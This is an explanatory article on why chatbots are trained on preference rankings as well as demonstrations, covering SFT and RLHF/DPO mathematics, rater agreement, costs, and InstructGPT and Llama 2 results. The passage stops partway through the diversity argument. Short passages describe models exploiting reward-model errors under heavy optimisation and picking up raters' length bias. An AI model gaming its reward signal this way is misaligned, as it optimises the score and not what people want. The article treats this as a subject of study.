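# Why chatbots are trained on preference rankings and not only on supervised examples

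## How a chatbot learns from examples and from rankings

Preference learning is a stage of chatbot training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers (demonstrations) that people or other models wrote. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of judgement in a simpler procedure. RLHF takes more computing, data and time than SFT, and a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations can already answer questions. Researchers have offered several reasons for the extra stage, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

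### What a base model does with a question

Every chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program samples one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In ordinary text, a question may be followed by something other than an answer, such as more questions or a remark that the question is important (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

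*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reprints a real failure from early work with GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

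These failures need not come from missing knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation correctly began with George W. Bush, but then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar details for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through preference learning and other later training stages, replied to the same words with only two sentences about Bush's presidency.

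*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch: the base model is trained to match the statistics of text, but users want something else, such as a good summary or a funny reply. Developers cannot train directly on what users want, because for many tasks, including humour, nobody can write it down as a formula. SFT and preference learning are two ways to train a model without such a formula.

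### Training on demonstrations

For SFT, developers collect prompts with a demonstration for each and go on training the base model on them. Write x for the prompt, y for the demonstration, y_t for its token at position t, and π for the probabilities that the model assigns. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

L_SFT = − Σ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y), summed over all the tokens of the demonstration.

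Suppose that a demonstration has three tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of about 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.55. Because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, the loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the whole demonstration word for word.

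The loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the demonstrator's next token, given the demonstrator's earlier tokens. It has no term for truth, usefulness or tone, so these qualities enter only through the choice of demonstrations. It also has no term for any other answer. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, raising the probability of the demonstrator's token lowers the total probability of the others, but the loss is the same whether that probability comes from mistakes or synonyms.

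Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training on different text, except that developers usually leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users. A modest amount of this training can change a model's answers substantially. The RLHF Book describes an exercise in which a one-billion-parameter base model is trained on human-written demonstrations. Before this training, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers properly. The contrast between Llama's rambling and Tülu's two sentences is therefore weak evidence that rankings help, since demonstrations alone can produce much of that change.

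A chatbot's answers can improve even when its loss does not. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The loss on demonstrations held back from training stopped improving after one pass through the data, but they trained for sixteen passes because human ratings of the answers kept rising.

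### Training on rankings

Chaudhari and colleagues describe SFT as copying behaviour that people like, and RLHF as trying to infer why they like it and training towards that goal. To do this, developers first sample two or more answers to a prompt from the model and have raters rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The raters are often hired contractors, but Jurafsky and Martin also describe datasets in which the rankings come from users' votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, or from another language model.

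The next step turns the pairs into a scoring rule, the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model: they remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

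P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Jurafsky and Martin adapt a pair of answers from a public dataset, in which somebody asks whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. Answer A is that it can help but may make you stink. Answer B is that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. If a half-trained reward model scored A at 2 and B at 1 (invented numbers), the difference would be 1. Since sigmoid(1) is 0.73, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A would be 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, a difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 5 would give more than 99%.

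Training compares the prediction with what the rater chose. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. The rater in the dataset chose A, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.31, and the correction would have been nearly three times as strong and in the other direction. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices.

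The scores have no natural zero. Adding ten to both r_A and r_B leaves the prediction at 73%, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The survey also points out that the formula makes a stronger assumption, that everybody's choices follow a single scoring rule. Real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, but the reward model fits one rule to all of them.

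Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the chatbot. They give the chatbot prompts, score the answers it writes, and adjust its probabilities to raise the expected score. This step uses reinforcement learning because the score arrives only when the answer is complete, and because ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through the step of choosing each token. The algorithm is most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update.

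The highest score is not quite the goal. A reward model is an approximation, and a chatbot that maximises it without restraint may end up exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model, the aim is to maximise

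expected value of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For a single sampled answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If the model has become four times as likely to give an answer as the SFT model was, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.14. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the same penalty to keep a model near its starting point, before present-day chatbots existed. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because the chatbot may otherwise end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. Jurafsky and Martin add that without the penalty the chatbot would tend to forget much of what it learned as a base model.

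This maximisation has an exact solution. The best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The ideal model is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its score, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If the SFT model gives the two garlic answers equal probability, their one-point difference in score makes the ideal model favour A by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Nobody can compute the ideal model directly, because that would mean summing over every possible answer, so PPO only approximates it.

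Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model. If the best model is a reweighted reference model, then the score of an answer can be read back from the two models' probabilities: it equals β times the logarithm of their ratio, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the unknown quantity cancels. Write ρ_w for π/π_ref on the preferred answer and ρ_l for the same ratio on the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is

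L_DPO = −log sigmoid(β log ρ_w − β log ρ_l).

At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger for pairs that the current probabilities put in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that weighting, the model could degenerate. The formula includes the reference model but no separate KL penalty, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. DPO needs two models in memory instead of PPO's four and samples no answers during training.

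### Why the demonstrations come first

Developers usually use both demonstrations and rankings. Chaudhari and colleagues report that leading models are trained first with SFT and then with RLHF, and Liu and colleagues still describe that order as standard in 2026. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the results, so no one has to rank them.

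Supervised training comes first for practical reasons. A rater who compares two lists of further questions cannot tell which is the better answer, because neither list answers the original question. According to the RLHF Book, most of the later steps, from collecting preference data to reinforcement learning, cannot run on a model that lacks a basic ability to follow instructions. Goldberg similarly argues that a scorer cannot reward a kind of reply that never appears among the model's samples, so some supervised training may have to introduce it first.

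A chatbot could not realistically learn by trial and error from nothing, because there are too many possible answers. Chaudhari and colleagues mention a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for one family of models, which allows roughly 10^450 different answers of a hundred tokens. The exact solution above also shows why the starting model matters. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs an enormous score to become common. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin describe preference learning as a nudge to a model that already performs well, whereas most reinforcement learning starts from random behaviour.

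DPO has a similar requirement. The preference pairs usually consist of answers from an SFT model, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend using that model as the reference. When it is unavailable, they first train a substitute on only the preferred answers, which is also SFT.

### Four differences between the stages

SFT and RLHF differ in at least four ways, and an argument for preference learning may depend on only one of them.

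One difference is who writes the answers. Demonstrations come from people or from another model, whereas the answers in a ranking usually come from the model in training or a closely related model. Neither method requires these sources, however. In rejection sampling, which Lambert covers alongside RLHF, developers sample several answers from a model, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and train the model on them with SFT, so it learns by imitating its own answers. Some preference datasets also contain answers from a wide range of unrelated models.

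The methods also differ in whether the model learns from bad answers. SFT trains the model only on answers to copy. DPO explicitly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and a low score in RLHF has a similar effect. Rejection sampling discards bad answers without training on them.

Raters can compare two answers and say which is better, or score each one from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Jurafsky and Martin note that scoring answers individually is much cheaper than comparing them in pairs. RLHF combines comparisons and scores, since people compare answers and the reward model turns those comparisons into scores. These scores have no fixed zero point, so a high score indicates that an answer is better than others to the same prompt but doesn't guarantee that it is good.

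Finally, training methods differ in whether the model writes new answers while it trains. On-policy methods, such as PPO, score new samples from the model as it changes, while offline methods, such as ordinary DPO, use a fixed dataset. In on-policy training, a reward model usually scores the new answers, so people may have made all their comparisons before the reinforcement learning began. The 2019 paper on human preferences also included a variant that kept collecting human labels and periodically retrained the reward model.

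| Method | Who writes the answers | Do bad answers count? | Feedback | New answers during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | No | None beyond the demonstration | No |
| Rejection sampling, then SFT | The model itself | No | Usually a score | Only between rounds |
| DPO | Usually the SFT model | Yes | Comparison | No |
| RLHF with PPO | The model in training | Yes | Comparisons, turned into scores | Yes |

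Plain SFT and RLHF differ in several ways, so if RLHF does better in an experiment that compares the two, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Comparing DPO on a set of preference pairs with SFT on only the preferred answers from those pairs gives better evidence about the effect of training on bad answers, because both methods use the same preferred answers.

The vocabulary of the debate obscures these distinctions. Goldberg, whose post is among the clearest statements of the case, counts any method with an external scoring function as "RL". The scorer may mark an answer or pick the best of several, as long as the model produces answers and gets feedback on them. His three arguments (from the variety of good wordings, from negative feedback and from invented facts) therefore support a broad family of methods rather than PPO in particular. A reader asked under the post whether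 a supervised loss on preferences might work without reinforcement learning, and DPO is a loss of that kind.

There are several reasons to add rankings to demonstrations, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right. People can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. Most prompts have many acceptable answers, but a demonstration shows only one. A model that gets feedback on its own answers can learn from the mistakes it makes. Demonstrations may train a model to assert facts it never learned. A suitable ranking or score can reward "I don't know" more than a wrong guess.

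## Judging an answer is easier than writing one

Meta hired people to write demonstrations for the chat versions of its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical paper on those models, reprints one as an example of the quality Meta wanted. The prompt is a request for a poem to help somebody remember the first ten elements, with a line for each. The poem meets the request, but its line for oxygen is "More than eight (or Oxygen) in atmospheric make". Most readers will notice at once that the line is clumsy. Writing a better one that keeps the chemistry, the order and the rhyme takes longer, and some people would not manage it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the clumsy line along with the rest of the poem. A rater shown this poem and a better one could choose the better one without being able to write either.

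Meta's researchers argue that because judging an answer is easier than writing one, comparisons are a cheap and quick way to supervise a model, people are more consistent when they compare than when they write, and a model trained on comparisons can become better than the people who train it. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives much the same reasons and calls preference annotation "much easier" than writing demonstrations, but it is restating Meta's explanation, so it isn't independent evidence.

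### What comparisons cost

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about fifty for each demonstration. Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta*, a newsletter post, put the cost of the preference data at about $25 million at market rates. If that price covers all the comparisons, each one cost nearly $18. For each comparison, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked how much better the chosen one was on a four-step scale. The dialogues averaged about four turns.

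In one early project, collecting judgements cost far more than collecting written examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their demonstrations were free, because people who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries. The 64,832 comparisons between summaries took thousands of hours of paid work.

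The raters first went through paid training. For each comparison, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. The researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room, checked their choices and dismissed the weakest performers. They did this because raters in OpenAI's 2019 work on human preferences had favoured summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Judging may be easier than writing, but the raters still needed instruction and supervision to do it well enough to train a model.

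Rankings save more human work once they have been used to train a reward model, because the reward model can score answers that no person has read, while a demonstration covers only one prompt. During Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model wrote a million summaries, about fifteen for every human comparison, and it could train on posts without a usable human summary. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. Their reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. But Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chatbot changes, so its annotators supplied new comparisons every week.

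The pairs in a ranking also overlap, so they yield less information than the same number of separate comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers at a time, and in a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to train on all the pairs from one prompt together.

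Reinforcement learning also took much more computing than supervised fine-tuning. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second. Both amounts were small compared with the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train the base model, GPT-3.

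A comparison is cheap to collect, but it also gives the model less information than a demonstration. A demonstration provides a target at every token, and the answers in Meta's preference data averaged 234 tokens. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit. Many of Meta's researchers favoured demonstrations at the start of the project because of this denser signal.

The obvious test would be to pay for equal hours of writing answers and comparing them, train one model on each set of data, and see which is better. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needs such a baseline, but say they left it out because it would have cost too much. Ouyang and colleagues think comparisons may not be the most efficient signal, and suggest that raters might instead edit the model's answers or write criticisms of them.

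### How far raters agree

Meta's *Llama 2* also argues that even proficient annotators differ a good deal in how they write, but are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers. Several projects measured how often two people choose the same answer from a pair, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Project | Who chose | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
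| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters and researchers | Summaries from a small SFT model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Summaries from a small SFT model | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters | All the training comparisons | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers | Two varied samples from one RLHF model | About 65% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data | Chatbot answers | 73% |
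| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied none | Chatbot answers | 77% |

These rates are well above chance but not especially high. If every pair had a right answer and raters erred independently, 72% agreement would mean each rater was right about 83% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise that more labels can average out. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time.

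None of this shows that people agree more when judging answers than when writing them, because there is no common scale for measuring agreement on the two tasks. Two people almost never write the same demonstration, but most differences in wording are not mistakes.

Raters can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, but choosing between two good answers is much harder. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice in 80.7% of pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the difference was clearer. As preference training improves the model, more of the pairs consist of two good answers.

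Raters' skill can therefore become a limit too. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk make about 6,000 comparisons between chatbots of different sizes. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but the workers barely distinguished that model from one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, do not believe the two models were equally capable. They blame the result on brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

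### The ceiling on imitation

The mathematics of SFT gives firmer support to the claim that demonstrations hold a model back. The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the demonstrators would. If one demonstration in ten is poor, a model that fits them perfectly will write a poor answer one time in ten. Suppose a reward model scores the poor answers 2 points below the others and β is 1. The reweighting formula for RLHF then multiplies the odds of a poor answer by e^(−2), which lowers its share from 10% to about 1.5%. Meta describes this effect in its own models, which learn to imitate the badly executed demonstrations along with the rest during SFT. Preference training then removes the worst answers first.

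Stricter checking of the demonstrations would achieve some of this improvement, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising an answer better than one they could write. Meta's stronger claim is that SFT can't teach a model to write better than the best annotators. A model may still produce an answer that none of them would have written, and they can recognise it as better, much as people who cannot paint can appreciate paintings. *Llama 2* hypothesises that RLHF is fundamentally what allows language models to write better than human annotators on some tasks.

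A supervised model can write better answers than the demonstrations it was trained on. A program can take the model's most probable token each time instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities, which tends to remove mistakes that only a few writers make. For example, Google trained a supervised model called T5 on "highlights" from news sites. Stiennon and colleagues report that raters liked its summaries of news articles better than the highlights themselves.

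Those demonstrations were poor, however. Raters also preferred the article's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to the highlights used as demonstrations. The researchers examined twenty cases in which raters strongly preferred the copied sentences. In thirteen, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in ten they included information that was not in the article. Imitation can evidently beat careless demonstrators, but this result is weak evidence that it can beat skilled ones.

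### Summaries that raters preferred to human ones

In the Reddit experiment, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether comparisons could make a model better than its demonstrations. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries written by the posters. They then collected comparisons between summaries from the models and the posters, and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters by RLHF. In the final evaluation, raters chose between a model's summary and the poster's, so a score of 50% would mean the model was as good as the demonstrations.

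The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger feedback model did better still. When raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, it received the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. It improved on every quality that the raters scored separately, most of all on coverage of the important points in the post.

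The gains also carried over to news articles, which the feedback models had never been trained to summarise. The larger feedback model clearly beat the supervised Reddit model on these articles and did almost as well as a same-sized model fine-tuned on news highlights, although its summaries were about half as long.

On Reddit posts, the supervised models came close to the level of their demonstrators and the feedback models surpassed it, as the ceiling argument predicts. But the demonstrators were ordinary Reddit users writing a line or two for their own readers. They had never seen the researchers' criteria for a good summary, which the raters had learned in training. A better test of the ceiling would compare the feedback models' summaries with summaries written by the trained raters. Also, nobody spent an equal amount of labour collecting demonstrations, so part of the feedback models'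 advantage may come from thousands of extra hours of human work and not from using judgments instead of demonstrations.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests. They hired about 40 contractors and trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Raters then compared each model's answers with those of the largest SFT model, using prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Plain GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, then the SFT models. The models with preference training, called InstructGPT, did best. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time.

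The same paper is better known for finding that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result is weak evidence about the effect of rankings, because GPT-3 had been trained on neither demonstrations nor rankings. The 73% figure is stronger evidence because it compares two models that started from the same base and the same demonstrations.

InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of its own raters, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

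The experiment still compares SFT alone with SFT plus more human data and about twelve times as much computing. Rankings also influenced the SFT baseline, because the team used reward-model scores to choose which version of it to keep. Ouyang and colleagues did not test the simpler option of training the model to imitate answers from part of the comparison data, which they left for later work. We therefore can't tell from the 73% whether the model benefited from the judgements themselves or from seeing more good answers.

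### Ranked tasks and right-or-wrong tasks

Askell and colleagues asked when learning from comparisons improves on imitation. For each task, they had pairs of a better and a worse answer. They trained one model to imitate the better answers and another as a reward model, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then tested both on new pairs, counting the answer with the higher score as the reward model's choice and the answer with the higher average probability per token as the imitation model's choice.

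Some of the tasks involved degrees of quality. In one, the models had to pick the better of two summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. In another, they picked the most sensible continuation of a description of an event, and in a third, the more pleasant of two situations. The reward models did far better on these tasks than models trained by imitation, and their lead often grew as the models got larger.

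The two methods performed about equally well on other tasks that had right and wrong answers, such as judging whether an action is morally acceptable or predicting the last word of a passage. The largest of these tests used about 500,000 Python functions with automatic tests. Models wrote eight versions of each function, and the researchers paired versions that passed with versions that failed. When they later generated 100 versions of each new function and checked whether each method's top-ranked version worked, the reward models had little advantage.

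Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to how imitation handles weaker answers. If summaries range from excellent to poor, developers can train only on the excellent ones and throw away most of the data, or train on many of them and teach the model to copy mediocre work. Comparisons avoid this choice because a mediocre summary can be used both as the better answer beside a bad one and as the worse answer beside a good one. When every correct answer is equally acceptable, developers can train the model to imitate all of them, and ranking adds little.

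People often ask chatbots for work that is easier to judge than to write. Ouyang and colleagues found that writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in their ranking data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a description of RLHF as suited to intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

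However, the experiment measured only how well models rank answers, not how well they write them. Askell and colleagues expected better reward models to produce better chatbots roughly in proportion, but they did not test this by training chatbots with them. The experiment also favors reward models, because they are trained to pick the better answer, while imitation models must use probabilities they learned for another purpose. Stiennon and colleagues had found that, on pairs of summaries from their feedback models, the probabilities from supervised models matched human choices no more often than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time.

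The result for right-or-wrong tasks does not always hold either. Askell and colleagues cite a study of mathematics problems, from the same year, in which a model trained to check solutions improved faster with more data than one trained to imitate them. The models in that study had only thousands of problems to learn from, whereas Askell and colleagues' models had already seen millions of Python files. They suspect that this earlier training is why imitation did so well on code.

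### Length and style

Most of the evidence for RLHF consists of people saying which answers they prefer. If raters like long or polished answers regardless of content, preference training will teach the model to produce them, and new raters with the same bias will judge the model to have improved.

Stiennon and colleagues took the problem seriously because their feedback models wrote longer summaries. In one of their examples, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. His own summary has 21 words. The feedback model's has 28 and also mentions that the date is tomorrow, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited.

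To separate length from other qualities, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They then calculated what the preference would have been at equal length. After this adjustment, the rate at which judges preferred the feedback models' summaries to the human ones fell by about five percentage points, but they still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

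The effect was larger on news articles. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the highlights 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, which removed about four-fifths of the advantage.

The preference for longer summaries is not all bias. A longer summary can include more of what matters, and raters were instructed to value coverage. If the extra words carry useful information, adjusting for length removes a real improvement along with any bias. How much length should count depends on what the reader wants from a summary, which can't be determined from the statistics.

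A clearer sign of bias is that the reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than the people it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Human evaluators did so 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the human figure was 76.4% and the reward model's only 62.6%.

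Further training can magnify such errors. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised models harder against an earlier reward model, human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell. With enough optimisation, higher predicted scores went with summaries that people liked less. RLHF's favourable results therefore depend on stopping training in time or keeping the KL penalty strong enough.

The instructions given to raters also shape a chatbot's style. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors before saying the pumpkin would probably be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

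Ratings can also rise while a model's other abilities decline, because they don't measure everything it can do. After preference training, InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the reinforcement learning, and raters liked the result about as much as the earlier version.

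### The case that demonstrations are enough

The opposing view is that developers need better demonstrations more than they need rankings, and *Llama 2* provides some of the evidence for it. Meta's team replaced millions of examples from other organisations' datasets with a smaller number of carefully written ones and saw a notable improvement. They concluded that tens of thousands were enough for high quality. They compare their finding to that of Zhou and colleagues (2023), whose study of a model called LIMA is usually cited for the claim that a limited set of clean demonstrations can be enough.

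In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on public collections of language tasks, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Each beat the model trained on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts in fewer than a third of comparisons.

Even less may be needed to make a base model converse like an assistant. In some experiments, Askell and colleagues did no fine-tuning and instead put fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. Large models then behaved like assistants and often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the conversations showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request. For very small datasets, such a prompt could work better than fine-tuning.

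These results are good evidence that a few excellent examples can do more than many indifferent ones, but they do not show that rankings would add nothing afterwards. InstructGPT's demonstrations produced better results than a million public examples, yet the model that also had preference training won 73% of the time against the model trained only on the demonstrations. Better writing from the contractors, or more careful selection of it, might have narrowed that gap. Testing this would require comparing the best available demonstrations with and without rankings, using the same base model.

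Meta's researchers examined 180 examples by hand and found, to their surprise, that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written. So they moved their annotators from writing answers to comparing them. If the model already writes as well as the annotators, training it on more of their answers is unlikely to improve it much.

A more serious challenge to the labour argument is that people need not write the demonstrations. In 2023, the developers of Alpaca and Vicuna trained these open models on answers from stronger chatbots. This avoids the expense of human writers and replaces the limit set by their skill with one set by the stronger model. *Llama 2* says these models were promising but fell short of commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT.

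Meta itself used a form of this method. It carried out rejection sampling only with its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the answers that the reward model selected. The smaller models could therefore benefit from human comparisons through ordinary SFT. Demonstrations may well be enough for a developer who can copy from a better model, but often only because somebody has already paid for the rankings that made that model good. A developer whose own model is the strongest available has no better model to copy from.

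Copying also complicates experiments, because a model trained only on another chatbot's answers may have indirectly picked up the effects of preference training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) uses the original Llama-7B as its base model because that model had not been through RLHF. It then trains the model on demonstrations and builds a reward model from the result, so that each stage starts from a known point.

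Models can stand in for the raters as well as for the writers. Meta asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to choose the better of two answers, and it agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the company's helpfulness comparisons. Meta's own reward model, trained for this task, agreed on 63.2%. GPT-4 was a weak judge by this measure, but it had not been trained on Meta's data and still did better than the other outside reward models in the test. If models can supply both the demonstrations and the judgements, the price of human labour is no longer a reason to prefer either method, and the case for rankings depends on how much a model can learn from them.

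The argument also depends on raters being able to tell which answer is better. A rater can check a summary of a Reddit post by reading the post, but a medical opinion or a long computer program may be nearly as hard to check as to write. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps bad judgements out of the data but leaves the model with less guidance on the hardest questions. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to be most useful where good demonstrations take exceptional skill or time. They suggested training models to help raters with tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the answers either.

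## Many answers can be right: the argument from diversity

A chatbot could explain why the sky is blue in thousands of ways, but a demonstration shows it only one. Goldberg's argument from diversity starts from this fact. During SFT, he writes, developers "punish" a model for even slight departures from the demonstrated text. This may confuse the model, and it may also make the model learn a phrasing that is difficult for it when it could already produce an equally valid one. A scorer who judges the whole answer can give a high score to any wording that answers the question well.

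Goldberg calls the diversity argument perhaps the most intuitive one against relying on SFT, but it never convinced him, because SFT works very well in practice and reinforcement learning is difficult. A reader of his post suggested that the tolerance for different right answers comes from asking which answer people prefer. If so, DPO should have it as much as PPO.

The post also sketches a scorer that accepts different wordings and needs no human raters. The chatbot writes its own answer, and a second model, trained to tell whether two texts mean the same thing, compares it with the demonstration. A paraphrase would get the full score, although SFT on the same demonstration would have made the paraphrase less likely.

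The word "diversity" can mean two things here. Tolerance of alternatives means that training doesn't penalize equally good wordings. Output diversity is how much the finished model's answers to one prompt differ. The argument supports only the first, though Goldberg's phrase "the diversity afforded by RL training" is easy to read as a promise of varied answers too. Training that tolerates many answers may still produce a model that keeps giving the same one, just as a teacher who accepts any sound essay may receive thirty copies of the same essay once the pupils find out which one got the best mark.

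### Three wordings of one answer

Suppose someone asks what causes the tides, and a model can give only three replies: "Mainly the Moon's gravity" (A), "Mostly the pull of the Moon" (B) and "The Moon's gravity, for the most part" (C). All three are equally good, and the model gives each a probability of one third. Real models have far more possible replies and generate them one token at a time, but three are enough to show what each kind of training does.

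If the demonstration is A, the SFT loss is −log(1/3), or 1.10. Training raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of B and C, although neither answer is wrong. A single update of moderate size might take the probabilities to 58%, 21% and 21%. If A remains the only demonstration, the loss keeps falling until the model gives A every time. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that always giving the target answer is the exact optimum of SFT when each prompt has only one target and nothing else constrains the model.

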